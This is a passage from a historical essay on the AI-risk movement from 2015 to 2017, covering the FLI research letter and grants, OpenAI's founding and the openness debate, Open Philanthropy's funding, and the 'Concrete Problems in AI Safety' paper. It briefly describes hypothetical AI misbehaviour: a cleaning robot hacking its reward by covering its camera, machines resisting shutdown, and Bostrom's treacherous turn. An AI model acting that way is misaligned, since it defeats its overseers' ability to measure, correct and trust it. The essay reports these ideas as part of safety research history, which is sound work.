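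These figures overstate MIRI's standing among academics. Six of the eight papers were technical reports that MIRI had published itself in 2014, and Soares wrote that MIRI had prepared a series of overview papers for the conference. Dewey worked at an institute that had long been close to MIRI. Kramár gave major input on the draft, and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI commented on it. The citations are better evidence of MIRI's access to the drafters than of its readership among computer scientists. Muehlhauser told supporters in his *February 2015 Newsletter* that the letter "cites several MIRI papers", but only the attachment does.

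"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cites nothing from LessWrong, partly because academics seldom cite forum threads. It includes decision theory among the long-term problems and cites MIRI papers on how an agent should reason about other agents whose behavior is correlated with its own. LessWrong's members had worked on similar puzzles since 2009, so the forum may have contributed to these papers, but the bibliography doesn't show whether it did.

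### Who received Musk's money

Musk announced his gift after the conference, and FLI invited researchers to compete for about $6 million of it. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why and reports nearly 300 applicants and 37 winning projects. Russell at Berkeley and Paul Christiano each led a project on how machines might learn what people value. Thomas Dietterich, the president of the society that publishes *AI Magazine*, received money to study how systems could recognize unfamiliar situations. Other winners worked on AI that explains its decisions, AI's effects on the economy, and human control of weapons.

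Bostrom received $1.5 million, about a fifth of the money awarded, for an AI policy center at Oxford and Cambridge. MIRI received $299,310, according to its *Grants and fundraisers* (2015). Of this, $250,000 was for three years of work on its technical agenda and $49,310 was for AI Impacts, Katja Grace's forecasting project. Owain Evans at FHI won $227,212 to study, with a future MIRI researcher, how to infer people's preferences when they behave irrationally. MIRI, FHI and Bostrom's center together received more than a quarter of the total.

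The grant competition involved many personal ties. Dewey, who had helped write the research agenda, was also heavily involved in administering the grants, and five applicants had worked for FHI or been associated with it. Open Philanthropy disclosed several friendships between its staff and applicants, but judged that the review panel had chosen proposals on their quality, without unduly favoring either mainstream academics or the people already working on AI safety.

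Open Philanthropy's other criticisms were mostly about haste. Reviewers told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and several applicants considered withdrawing because applying seemed like too much work for the money. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds. This may be one reason deep learning was underrepresented among the winners, which in hindsight was the program's most serious weakness.

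MIRI gained more from the change in mood than from the grants. *2015 in review* (2016) records $166,943 from FLI out of nearly $1.6 million in contributions that year. Shortly after the conference, MIRI decided to prepare for growth, and it expanded its research team from three people to six during the year. Russell and Selman became its advisers. MIRI's staff also built closer relationships with people at DeepMind, Google Brain and other companies. Some critics later thought the founding of OpenAI had broken this spirit of cooperation.

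### What the mild wording cost

One can read the letter as a retreat. On this view, thousands of people signed because FLI had removed every claim that made the rationalist community unusual, and they were endorsing something close to ordinary good engineering. LeCun's signature fits this reading well. It would also explain why the researchers' opinions seem to have changed so little afterward.

Others would call the letter a success despite appearances, because its attachment introduced the community's research problems to computer scientists under Russell's name. The *AI Magazine* version supports this view, since it presented self-improving machines, resistance to shutdown and MIRI's reports to readers who would never have visited LessWrong. Even in this form, the agenda was accused of being anti-AI, a charge Russell and colleagues felt obliged to "vigorously contest". A blunter letter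 would surely have lost some of the signatories whose names made it newsworthy.

The second reading is closer to the truth, but something important did get lost. Computer science took up a list of research problems without the forecast that made them urgent for Yudkowsky, which was that a superintelligent machine would very probably be disastrous unless someone solved them first. The comparison with home insurance justifies only a "modest investment", in the drafters' words, and the field got roughly that. Someone who accepted the full argument would have wanted far more, and might have asked whether companies should be building such machines at all.

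Soares told MIRI's supporters that much of the current momentum could "plausibly be traced back" to the community's exchanges at early summits or on blogs. He was thanking donors, but he was right about Tallinn, who had read Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias and went on to help found FLI and pay for its conference. LessWrong played a smaller part. Krakovna looked for volunteers there, and her post may have brought some of the rationalists who came to FLI's early meetings.

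A livelier LessWrong could hardly have changed the San Juan conference, since the organizers chose the guests and told nobody else. The grant competition also had enough applicants. MIRI was short of researchers, and a larger LessWrong readership might have brought in more, but MIRI was recruiting through summer workshops and a fellowship program run with CFAR. In the same year it opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a separate site for specialists, where its researchers and collaborators published 139 posts by the end of December. A few years earlier, some of those posts would probably have gone on LessWrong.

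## The founding of OpenAI, 2015

On 11 December 2015, eleven months after the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a small group of AI researchers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in promised funding. It later released ChatGPT, and by 2026 it was a company worth more than $850 billion, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*. Nothing else that came out of concern about AI risk in these years grew as large. But some of the people who had spread that concern, especially Yudkowsky, came to think that OpenAI's launch had made the danger worse.

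Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the dispute has made the founding unusually easy to study. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gathers emails released in the lawsuit and others that OpenAI published. Each side had an interest in what became public, so the collection may lack messages that would embarrass both. But the founders wrote these emails at the time, without expecting a jury to read them.

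### From a warning to a plan

Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley program that funds and advises startups. In early 2015 he published two blog posts on what he called superhuman machine intelligence, one about why people should fear it and one about what they should do. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) made the familiar argument that such a machine could wipe people out through indifference while pursuing another goal. He compared this to the way people kill bacteria without malice when they wash their hands. He also called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject.

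On 25 May Altman emailed Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at YC, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid like startup employees if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

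Even if nobody can stop AI, it doesn't follow from Altman's argument that another competitor would make it safer. The new laboratory would have to be more careful than Google without making Google less careful. Altman didn't discuss either condition in the email, though he did promise to "aggressively support all regulation".

A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought the safest kind of future, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious. None of the five was an AI researcher or came from MIRI or FHI. Altman also suggested holding back a planned letter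 on regulation until the laboratory was running. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

Isaacson writes that Musk held dinners in this period with Thiel, Reid Hoffman and other former PayPal colleagues to discuss how to counter Google and make AI safer. In his account, Musk and Altman settled on a nonprofit laboratory at a small dinner in Palo Alto.

### Recruitment and the announcement

By November the planned board had shrunk to Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet whom they were trying to hire from Google, with two outsiders to be added later. Altman wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk didn't comment on that clause, but he objected to the tie with YC and thought that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Yet he later complained that OpenAI had betrayed its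 mission by adding a for-profit arm.

Most of the emails from the last weeks before the launch are about hiring. Greg Brockman, who was assembling the team, offered recruits $175,000 a year and a small share in YC's startups. He wanted the announcement to appeal to researchers by presenting OpenAI as a neutral group that cared about "humanity winning" rather than any one company winning. Musk wanted it to appeal to the general public too. He insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and said he would cover whatever the other donors didn't.

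On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". Its people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the field's main conference. Altman proposed raising each salary by $100,000 to $200,000. Sutskever gave his final word on joining little more than an hour before the announcement.

Three days earlier, Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs. Both drafts referred to spreading AI technology "as broadly as possible". The published wording, which Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, was that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Few of OpenAI's critics that month gave much weight to the word "safely".

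### Why they did it

Testifying in Oakland in April 2026, Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI to his old argument with Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for favoring human beings, as Fortune (2026) reported. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him on how he responded: "What would be the opposite of Google? An open-source nonprofit." By this account, Musk feared Google because he feared AI and because Page, who ran Google, didn't seem to mind if AI replaced people.

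Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI depended on the founders' charitable purpose, so he had a strong reason to stress it. His own lawyer led him to say that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it. He later acknowledged that his own AI company is for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Lawyers for the two sides disputed how much AI safety had ever mattered to him.

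The older evidence supports him in part. He had been warning about AI in public since June 2014 and had given $10 million for research, so he can't have invented the worry for the trial. In April 2016, when a reporter asked about Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Musk's fears were "hysterical", Musk wrote to an aide that AI called for caution and that no one company or person should control it. "That is why we created OpenAI," he added. But in his private emails to the other founders, he dwelt on the danger from DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In these emails Musk feared what Demis Hassabis might do with a machine that obeyed him, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky mainly feared that a machine would not obey anyone.

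On 18 May 2026 the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The judge said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal, as PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported.

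Altman described another motive for joining in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025). Asked how OpenAI had attracted such good researchers for less money than its rivals paid, he said the pitch was "just come build AGI". He said this was so heretical in 2015 that it put off nearly everyone except original thinkers. People who joined for that reason may also have worried about AI risk, but the pitch Altman described didn't appeal to that worry.

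The choice of remedy is probably better evidence of the founders' motives than anyone's recollection. People who feared only Google's power could have lobbied for regulation, which Altman postponed, and people who feared only uncontrolled machines could have funded research on controlling them, as Musk had done in January. Starting a laboratory to create general AI makes most sense for people who also wanted to build it. Fear of AI risk still mattered, because it made the subject seem worth $1 billion and explains the unusual clause about humanity's safety. Facebook, by contrast, was also competing with Google for AI researchers but simply opened a corporate laboratory.

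### What the founders took from Bostrom

Altman acknowledged his debt to *Superintelligence* in his blog post, and Musk had recommended the book in his tweet. A commenter under *OpenAI Email Archives* says both men met Bostrom at least once in 2015. They took from Bostrom the claim that a superhuman machine was possible and could kill everyone by pursuing an ordinary goal.

OpenAI's founders accepted Bostrom's account of the danger of superintelligent AI, but not his view of what would happen if several teams raced to build it. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Musk said people disagreed about whether the world should have many AIs or a few, and "we think probably many is good". Altman explained that people protect themselves against a villain because most people are good and can act together, and he expected many AIs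 to hold a bad one in check in the same way. This would work only if the AIs stayed roughly equal in capability. Bostrom thought an explosive takeoff was likely, in which the leading AI could get too far ahead for the others to check it. He also expected racing teams to skimp on safety.

None of the founders' 2015 emails in the archive mentions Yudkowsky or LessWrong, but his institute, MIRI, was in contact with the founders. On launch day, in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), its director, Nate Soares, wrote that he had been talking with Altman and Brockman as their team came together. Soares therefore knew about the laboratory before the public did, while some of its plans were still undecided. He did not say in the post whether he tried to change them.

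### How the community reacted

In the same post, Soares wrote that he was "excited" to see OpenAI join the field and "optimistic" that it would produce promising work on alignment as well as on making AI more capable. At the time, a LessWrong member cited Soares as a sign that the two organizations would work together. In November 2021 Soares struck out the sentence and added a correction, saying that as far as he could remember, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" and had expressed only the optimism.

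That member was writing in *Introducing OpenAI*, the forum's thread about the launch. By then LessWrong's members were discussing the site's future. By 14 December, other members' posts were linking to *LessWrong 2.0*, Vaniver's proposal to close the site to new posts.

The thread had about 40 comments, most of them wary. One of the first commenters objected that free publication would speed up all AI research without helping safe AI in particular. Another was reminded of bioweapons and doubted that giving everyone equal access was the way to avoid disaster. A third had heard Altman talk about AI safety for months and had been sure he was arranging to fund MIRI. Someone replied that he chose differently because MIRI was more of a think tank, its work was abstract and hard to measure, and a new organization gave the founders more control.

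In the comments, one member pointed out that someone who doesn't expect one AI to race ahead of all the others has good reason to prefer many slightly superhuman AIs to a single one. Someone replied that whoever owned the most processors would then run the largest "AI farm" and have the most power. This is a serious problem for Altman's idea of a balance among many AIs, because publishing a program doesn't give anyone the hardware to run it at scale. Another commenter defended the founders' talk of openness as politically necessary, since a $1 billion project with such famous backers would otherwise look like a grab for power. Someone else noted that nothing would force OpenAI to keep publishing if it later decided that this was unwise.

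The thread was small beside what was happening elsewhere.

| Where | When | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News, on the announcement | 11 December | 376 |
| Hacker News, on Levy's interview | 11 December | 171 |
| LessWrong, *Introducing OpenAI* | After the announcement | About 40 |
| Slate Star Codex, *Should AI Be Open?* | 17 December | 798 |

The figures for Hacker News, a technology forum that YC runs, come from *HN Time Capsule* (2025) by Andrej Karpathy, who was one of OpenAI's first researchers. Hacker News readers had an obvious interest in a YC project, and counts of comments don't measure quality. For example, the first comment under Alexander's essay is about a Jules Verne novel. Still, Alexander's blog drew roughly twenty times as many comments as LessWrong, where he had made his name. One contributor to the LessWrong thread had even posted an argument on Hacker News first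 and then linked to it from LessWrong.

### The case against openness

Alexander began with a fable in which rich and thoughtful people in 1920 worry that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, which destroys a hemisphere if the maker gets a detail wrong, and they mail the instructions to every household.

He imagines two AI developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as it takes, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, he argues, Dr. Amoral will win unless Dr. Good has a large advantage, such as having all the best researchers on his team. Publishing the work as it is done would remove that advantage, because Dr. Amoral could download it, skip the testing and switch on the AI first.

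Levy had asked what would happen if "Dr. Evil" used OpenAI's work. Alexander thought this was the wrong worry. He wrote that if anyone at all had usable control over the first superintelligence, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory".

The danger depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. Alexander granted that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness has benefits, since it prevents anyone from gaining power through sole possession of AI. But he thought a fast takeoff quite possible. On a rough scale of the evolutionary work needed to produce a mind, he put cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99 and people at 100, with nearly all the differences that matter in the last stretch. If AI crosses that stretch quickly, there will be little time in which everyone can own an AI that works and is still under control. If it improves fast but obeys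 its user, Dr. Evil becomes a real problem after all, which is a reason not to publish. Control might also be hard. Google can patch Google Maps when it tells people to drive off a cliff, but the makers of a machine more powerful than they are might not be able to correct it.

Alexander said much less about a world where progress is slow and control is hard, which arguably comes closest to describing the decade that followed. In such a world, openness lets many people study an AI's faults, but it also gives everyone a copy of the faulty AI. Neither side of the 2015 argument said much about which effect would be larger.

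A better reply to Alexander than the one Altman gave Levy is that publishing hurts Dr. Good only if he is ahead. Musk believed that the leading laboratory belonged to a company whose co-founder was content to see humanity replaced, so in his eyes Dr. Amoral was already winning, and OpenAI had little of value to give away. Alexander almost made this argument. People in the field had told him that competition was intensifying faster than anyone had expected, and he ended up suspecting that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by people who saw no other way to get any safety research done.

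### The founders' answer

The essay reached OpenAI's founders within about two weeks. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out in the archive emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket. The writer warned that openness was "not some sort of panacea" and might increase the risk, linked to Alexander's essay, and asked for counterarguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman.

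Sutskever answered within the hour. He accurately summarized the essay as arguing that if a fast takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He didn't dispute the argument, and wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

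This is the clearest case in 2015 or 2016 of people who were building AI answering a writer from the rationalist community, though Alexander didn't receive the answer. The earlier emails suggest that he didn't change the founders' minds. In June 2015 Altman had already planned an "ongoing conversation" about what to publish, and in November he had proposed letting the board block dangerous releases. Altman told Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone", but the founders had never fully held that position in private. Alexander and his commenters were attacking a policy that the founders regarded partly as a way to hire people.

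Brockman gave a more candid version in March 2016, when a *Wired* fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He answered that this seemed best in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI did become less open, and it did not release the trained parameters of GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. Altman still defends individual empowerment and has even favored publishing more, but he now presents authoritarian governments as the alternative, whereas in 2015 he presented Google as the alternative.

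### Two verdicts on the launch

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" in the field. He added that the net impact of the life of everyone who took part was their contribution to this harm, "plus a rounding error".

Altman gave his verdict in February 2023, also on Twitter. He credited Yudkowsky with having been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and thought he had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. By then the two men were in what a Bloomberg newsletter, reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), called a "bitter feud". Yudkowsky had spent twenty years warning about AGI, so the tribute was also a taunt. The emails of 2015 don't confirm Altman's claim. They point to Google, and his blog post points to Bostrom. But Altman knew what had influenced him, and Bostrom's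 book carried some of Yudkowsky's ideas. Yudkowsky could have helped to inspire OpenAI and also been right that it was a disaster.

LessWrong members argued in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* about whether the company's founding had been a disaster. One of them described how it might have done harm. Having two leading laboratories instead of one made it harder for anyone to agree to slow down. OpenAI had encouraged the belief that researchers should give everything away, which would put pressure on a laboratory to share its work even if it later had good reason for secrecy. By publishing how reliably its language models improved with size, OpenAI had also shown other companies where to invest.

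Others doubted there had been much cooperation to destroy. One thought an out-of-control race had long been under way, and asked whether GPT-3 was a different kind of escalation from AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind had announced in 2016. Another pointed out that DeepMind had far more resources, so if it had been the first to discover what large language models could do, people might have had less time between seeing what AGI would look like and having it. A third compared openness between laboratories to the inspections under arms treaties between America and Russia, which let each side see what the other is doing. The reply was that rivals could share information with one another without publishing it to the world.

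Yudkowsky seems to have thought the situation before December 2015 was better than it was. The consensus in Puerto Rico that many challenges lay ahead committed nobody to anything. Google and Facebook had already bid against each other for DeepMind, and Musk had tried to stop the sale. OpenAI made the competition fiercer, as the counteroffers on launch day show, but didn't start it. Yudkowsky's later pessimism also extended well beyond OpenAI. According to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he announced in April 2022 that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%.

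Even on a milder view of the harm, the warnings about AI risk backfired by contributing to OpenAI's founding. The argument about AI risk has two parts that a listener can separate. The first is that superhuman AI would be the most powerful technology ever made, and the second is that nobody knows how to make it safe, so people should solve that problem before building it. An ambitious person who believes the first part and thinks others will go ahead anyway has a strong reason to build it before they do. Bostrom's idea of a decisive advantage makes being first look even more valuable. Altman's May 2015 email follows this reasoning almost step by step, and Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel had already had a similar result.

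If so, the number of powerful people who took up the community's ideas is a poor measure of its success. The community had persuaded Musk and Altman that AI was dangerous, but had little to offer them as a plan. LessWrong's reading group on *Superintelligence* reached the chapters on strategy in March 2015, two months before Altman's email, and those chapters drew fewer comments than any other part of the book. A more active forum might have worked out what someone like Musk should do instead of starting a laboratory. Someone would still have had to take that answer to Musk and Altman, who were deciding the matter by email and over dinner, and who valued openness largely because it helped them hire. After the launch, people who shared the worry could only try to influence OpenAI through closer involvement, as Open Philanthropy did with a $30 million grant in 2017.

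## Open Philanthropy's money and the move into universities and labs, 2015 to 2017

Holden Karnofsky, the executive director of Open Philanthropy, had once refused to recommend MIRI to donors, and explained why in a long critique on LessWrong in 2012. Four years later he made AI risk a major priority for his organization, and in 2017 he joined OpenAI's board as part of the $30 million grant. He also wrote about what had changed his mind. Few other funders have left such a detailed account, and it makes it possible to see how much LessWrong contributed to the change.

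### The critique of 2012

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. He enjoyed Overcoming Bias and liked how these people reasoned, but he doubted that they could accomplish much. By June 2010 he thought it was a shame that many people laughed off the subject, as he wrote on GiveWell's blog (2010), but he didn't consider MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, a strong opportunity for donors.

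He was most troubled that hardly any experts endorsed the institute's argument. He assumed they had good objections and weren't bothering to state them. By 2012 he thought he had found one such objection in the idea he had put to Jaan Tallinn, that an AI could work like Google Maps.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky called such a system a "tool" and distinguished it from an "agent", which carries out the action it has calculated. He argued that programmers could usually build a tool instead of an agent. Some of the institute's supporters answered that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of friendly AI, because using it would slow them down.

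He also put the chance of disaster from a supposedly friendly machine above 90%, even if 100 brilliant experts had checked the proof of its safety, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. To support this, he quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still find mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

Karnofsky, a funder who declined to support the institute, posted his critique only on LessWrong in 2012 because he believed that "everyone who would be interested in this post will see it here". Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser replied on the forum, where anyone could join in, and Karnofsky answered them in the comments. Muehlhauser had seen a draft and generally agreed with the complaints about the institute's past competence.

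### What changed Karnofsky's mind

On 6 September 2016 he published a summary of his new views, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and a much longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The longer one gives enough detail to sort the influences on him by source.

| Source | What happened | What Karnofsky concluded |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Members published articles on effective giving in 2010 and held a contest for the best one | The community cared about altruism more than he had thought |
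| Private conversations | He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in machine learning | Their colleagues mostly ignored AI risk or feared looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have a good objection |
| Private conversations | He got to know staff at MIRI and FHI | They argued from sizeable probabilities, not from tiny chances of enormous harm |
| Public events | AI researchers responded to *Superintelligence* | None of the criticism was compelling, and no researcher used his tool argument |
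| Public events | His organization sent people to the Puerto Rico conference | The strong hidden objections he had assumed did not exist |
| Technical progress | Deep learning and reinforcement learning advanced | Agents might be easier to build than tools, and harder to inspect |

One of Karnofsky's conversations with MIRI is public. In January 2014 he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, who published the transcript as a *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*. Yudkowsky began by saying that he knew Karnofsky's opinions mostly from the Effective Altruism Summit, an in-person event. Less than two years after the LessWrong exchange, the two sides were following each other's thinking mainly by meeting.

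Karnofsky describes the response to *Superintelligence* as the most dramatic influence. He had skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky already knew the argument, but the book's reception showed him how experts responded to it.

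He may overstate the book's influence on him. In June 2014, a month before it came out, he wrote that his best guess was that researchers were neglecting a problem they could usefully work on. The conversations in San Francisco had probably partly persuaded him by then. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI. He considered his changing social circle a relatively minor factor, but that is hard for anyone to judge about himself.

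Karnofsky came to believe that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so the experts' silence was not evidence against the argument. If that is right, he could have accepted the argument years earlier from writers on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. But he had no way to tell their good ideas from their bad ones, and a busier forum would only have given him more of both. The forum did have one indirect effect, since Karnofsky writes that MIRI later fixed some of the faults he had criticized and that this improved his opinion of it.

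### The grants

Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March 2015. Karnofsky then hesitated, because he thought Musk's gift and the publicity might have left little for another donor to do. His doubts had faded by 2016, when he made the full case for the priority in a post for Open Philanthropy, then an offshoot of GiveWell. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that someone would develop "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Few other donors were interested, and Musk was now focusing on OpenAI.

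Before publishing, Karnofsky's team asked 35 AI researchers they didn't know well for confidential conversations, deliberately seeking out skeptics, and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because several prominent researchers who seemed likely to be very skeptical declined to talk. Karnofsky also acknowledged that he might be in an "echo chamber".

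| Date | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | FLI's grant program | $1,186,000 | Up to three years |
| August 2016 | Russell's center at Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Five years |
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | One year |
| March 2017 | FHI | $1,995,425 | |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | Three years |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | Three years |

These grants add up to about $43 million, of which OpenAI received 70%.

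The Berkeley grant launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy (2016) expected that a well-funded center at a major university would let researchers build careers on AI safety and make the subject a normal part of computer science. Russell did not plan to announce a center without substantial new money, so it probably would not have opened that year without the grant.

MIRI received less than half as much per year, after an unusually thorough review. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI submitted five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics assessed them, and program officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. They concluded that the five results together were comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed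 that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked the time for a long exchange. This defense has some support, since Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. In 2017 a leading machine learning researcher gave a very positive review of one of the five results, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy (2017) then increased its support to about half of MIRI's budget, though it remained skeptical because of most of its advisers' opinions.

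Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant to MIRI partly as a reward for earlier work. It credited MIRI with writing in depth about the problem of giving AI human values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did. But it also thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to be associated with it. Open Philanthropy also funded Russell, to make the subject respectable.

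### Spending while the forum declined

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017), Sebastian Farquhar estimated the whole field's spending. He counted organizations that explicitly worked to reduce the danger from superintelligent machines and left out mainstream research that might prove relevant.

| Year | Spending on AI safety | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Slow decline |
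| 2015 | $3.28 million | Steep drop begins |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Drop continues; members start a revival effort |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | The rebuilt site opens |

In 2014 MIRI and FHI did nearly all the work on AI safety. By 2016 more than 50 organizations had some program on it. Some of the growth in spending came from higher pay, since several important researchers had left MIRI, FHI and FLI for DeepMind or OpenAI. Farquhar assumed that a researcher in industry cost $300,000 a year, and noted that someone who moved from a poorly funded nonprofit to OpenAI might appear in his figures as a tenfold increase in spending without doing any more work.

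The sums in the table are too small to suggest that institutions replaced the forum. At $100,000 a person, the money spent in 2016 would have employed about 65 people, surely far fewer than had stopped commenting on LessWrong. Jobs could still have drawn away the few writers whom everyone else came to read, but posts had been falling since 2011, well before this money arrived.

At the end of 2016 MIRI still had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each, so outsiders had not taken over the research. Work on strategy, meaning what governments and laboratories should do, was growing much more slowly, with budgets up only about 20% in 2016. LessWrong's reading group had neglected strategy, and the new money did little to make up for that.

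### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Universities and companies also needed research problems that a machine learning specialist could work on without embarrassment. In June 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of them in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper is about accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people choose the wrong objective or are careless about how a system learns. It describes five problems, most of which are easy to picture with a cleaning robot:

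1. Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.
2. Reward hacking: the robot gets its reward when it sees no mess, so it covers its camera.
3. Scalable oversight: people can't check everything the robot does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
4. Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with its mop, but not by putting it in an electrical socket.
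5. Distributional shift: habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Much of this was familiar to LessWrong's readers. Yudkowsky's essay on the literal-minded wish-granter is about side effects, and the document attached to the Puerto Rico letter described a robot vacuum cleaner that hacked its reward. The paper added a survey of the machine learning literature and focused on problems that were ready for experiments. None of the five problems is about an AI that rapidly improves itself or about decision theory, the subject the forum had contributed to most.

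Chris Olah of Google announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), where he described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". This was a fair description of much of LessWrong, though Olah and his co-authors already knew the community. Amodei had joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011, and Christiano had worked with MIRI and taken part in LessWrong's reading group. Both men, together with Olah and a fourth co-author, Jacob Steinhardt, were the advisers who reviewed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy, so the people who brought the subject into machine learning were also helping to decide who got money for it. Karnofsky had been asking his advisers which technical problems mattered most, and two days after Olah's announcement he updated his own post with a link to the paper.

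They had good reason to avoid speculation. Conn (2016), interviewing Amodei for FLI in *Transcript*, recalled that she had watched all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI and noticed how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. A doctoral student could work on reward hacking without offending those researchers. The list was still in use years later, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for aspects of those cases that the original framework had missed.

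But the paper emphasized experiments, and experiments on the systems of 2016 could not have detected Bostrom's treacherous turn. Someone who learned about AI safety only from the paper might not have known to worry about it.

### What AI researchers thought in 2016

Katja Grace, who had run the reading group, and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences. They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 responded. Scott Alexander reported the results on Slate Star Codex, where he disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend.

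The survey included Russell's version of the argument that advanced AI might have badly chosen goals. Of those who answered, 70% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. 63% considered working on the problem at the time less valuable than other work in AI, and about 8% considered it more valuable. Yet 47% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more, and only 11% thought it should do so less.

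Alexander concluded that anyone who still said real AI researchers didn't believe in safety research was "just empirically wrong". He was right, though the response rate was 22%, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. He also noted that Russell's wording sounded normal and unthreatening. Researchers might have agreed less often with Yudkowsky's version.

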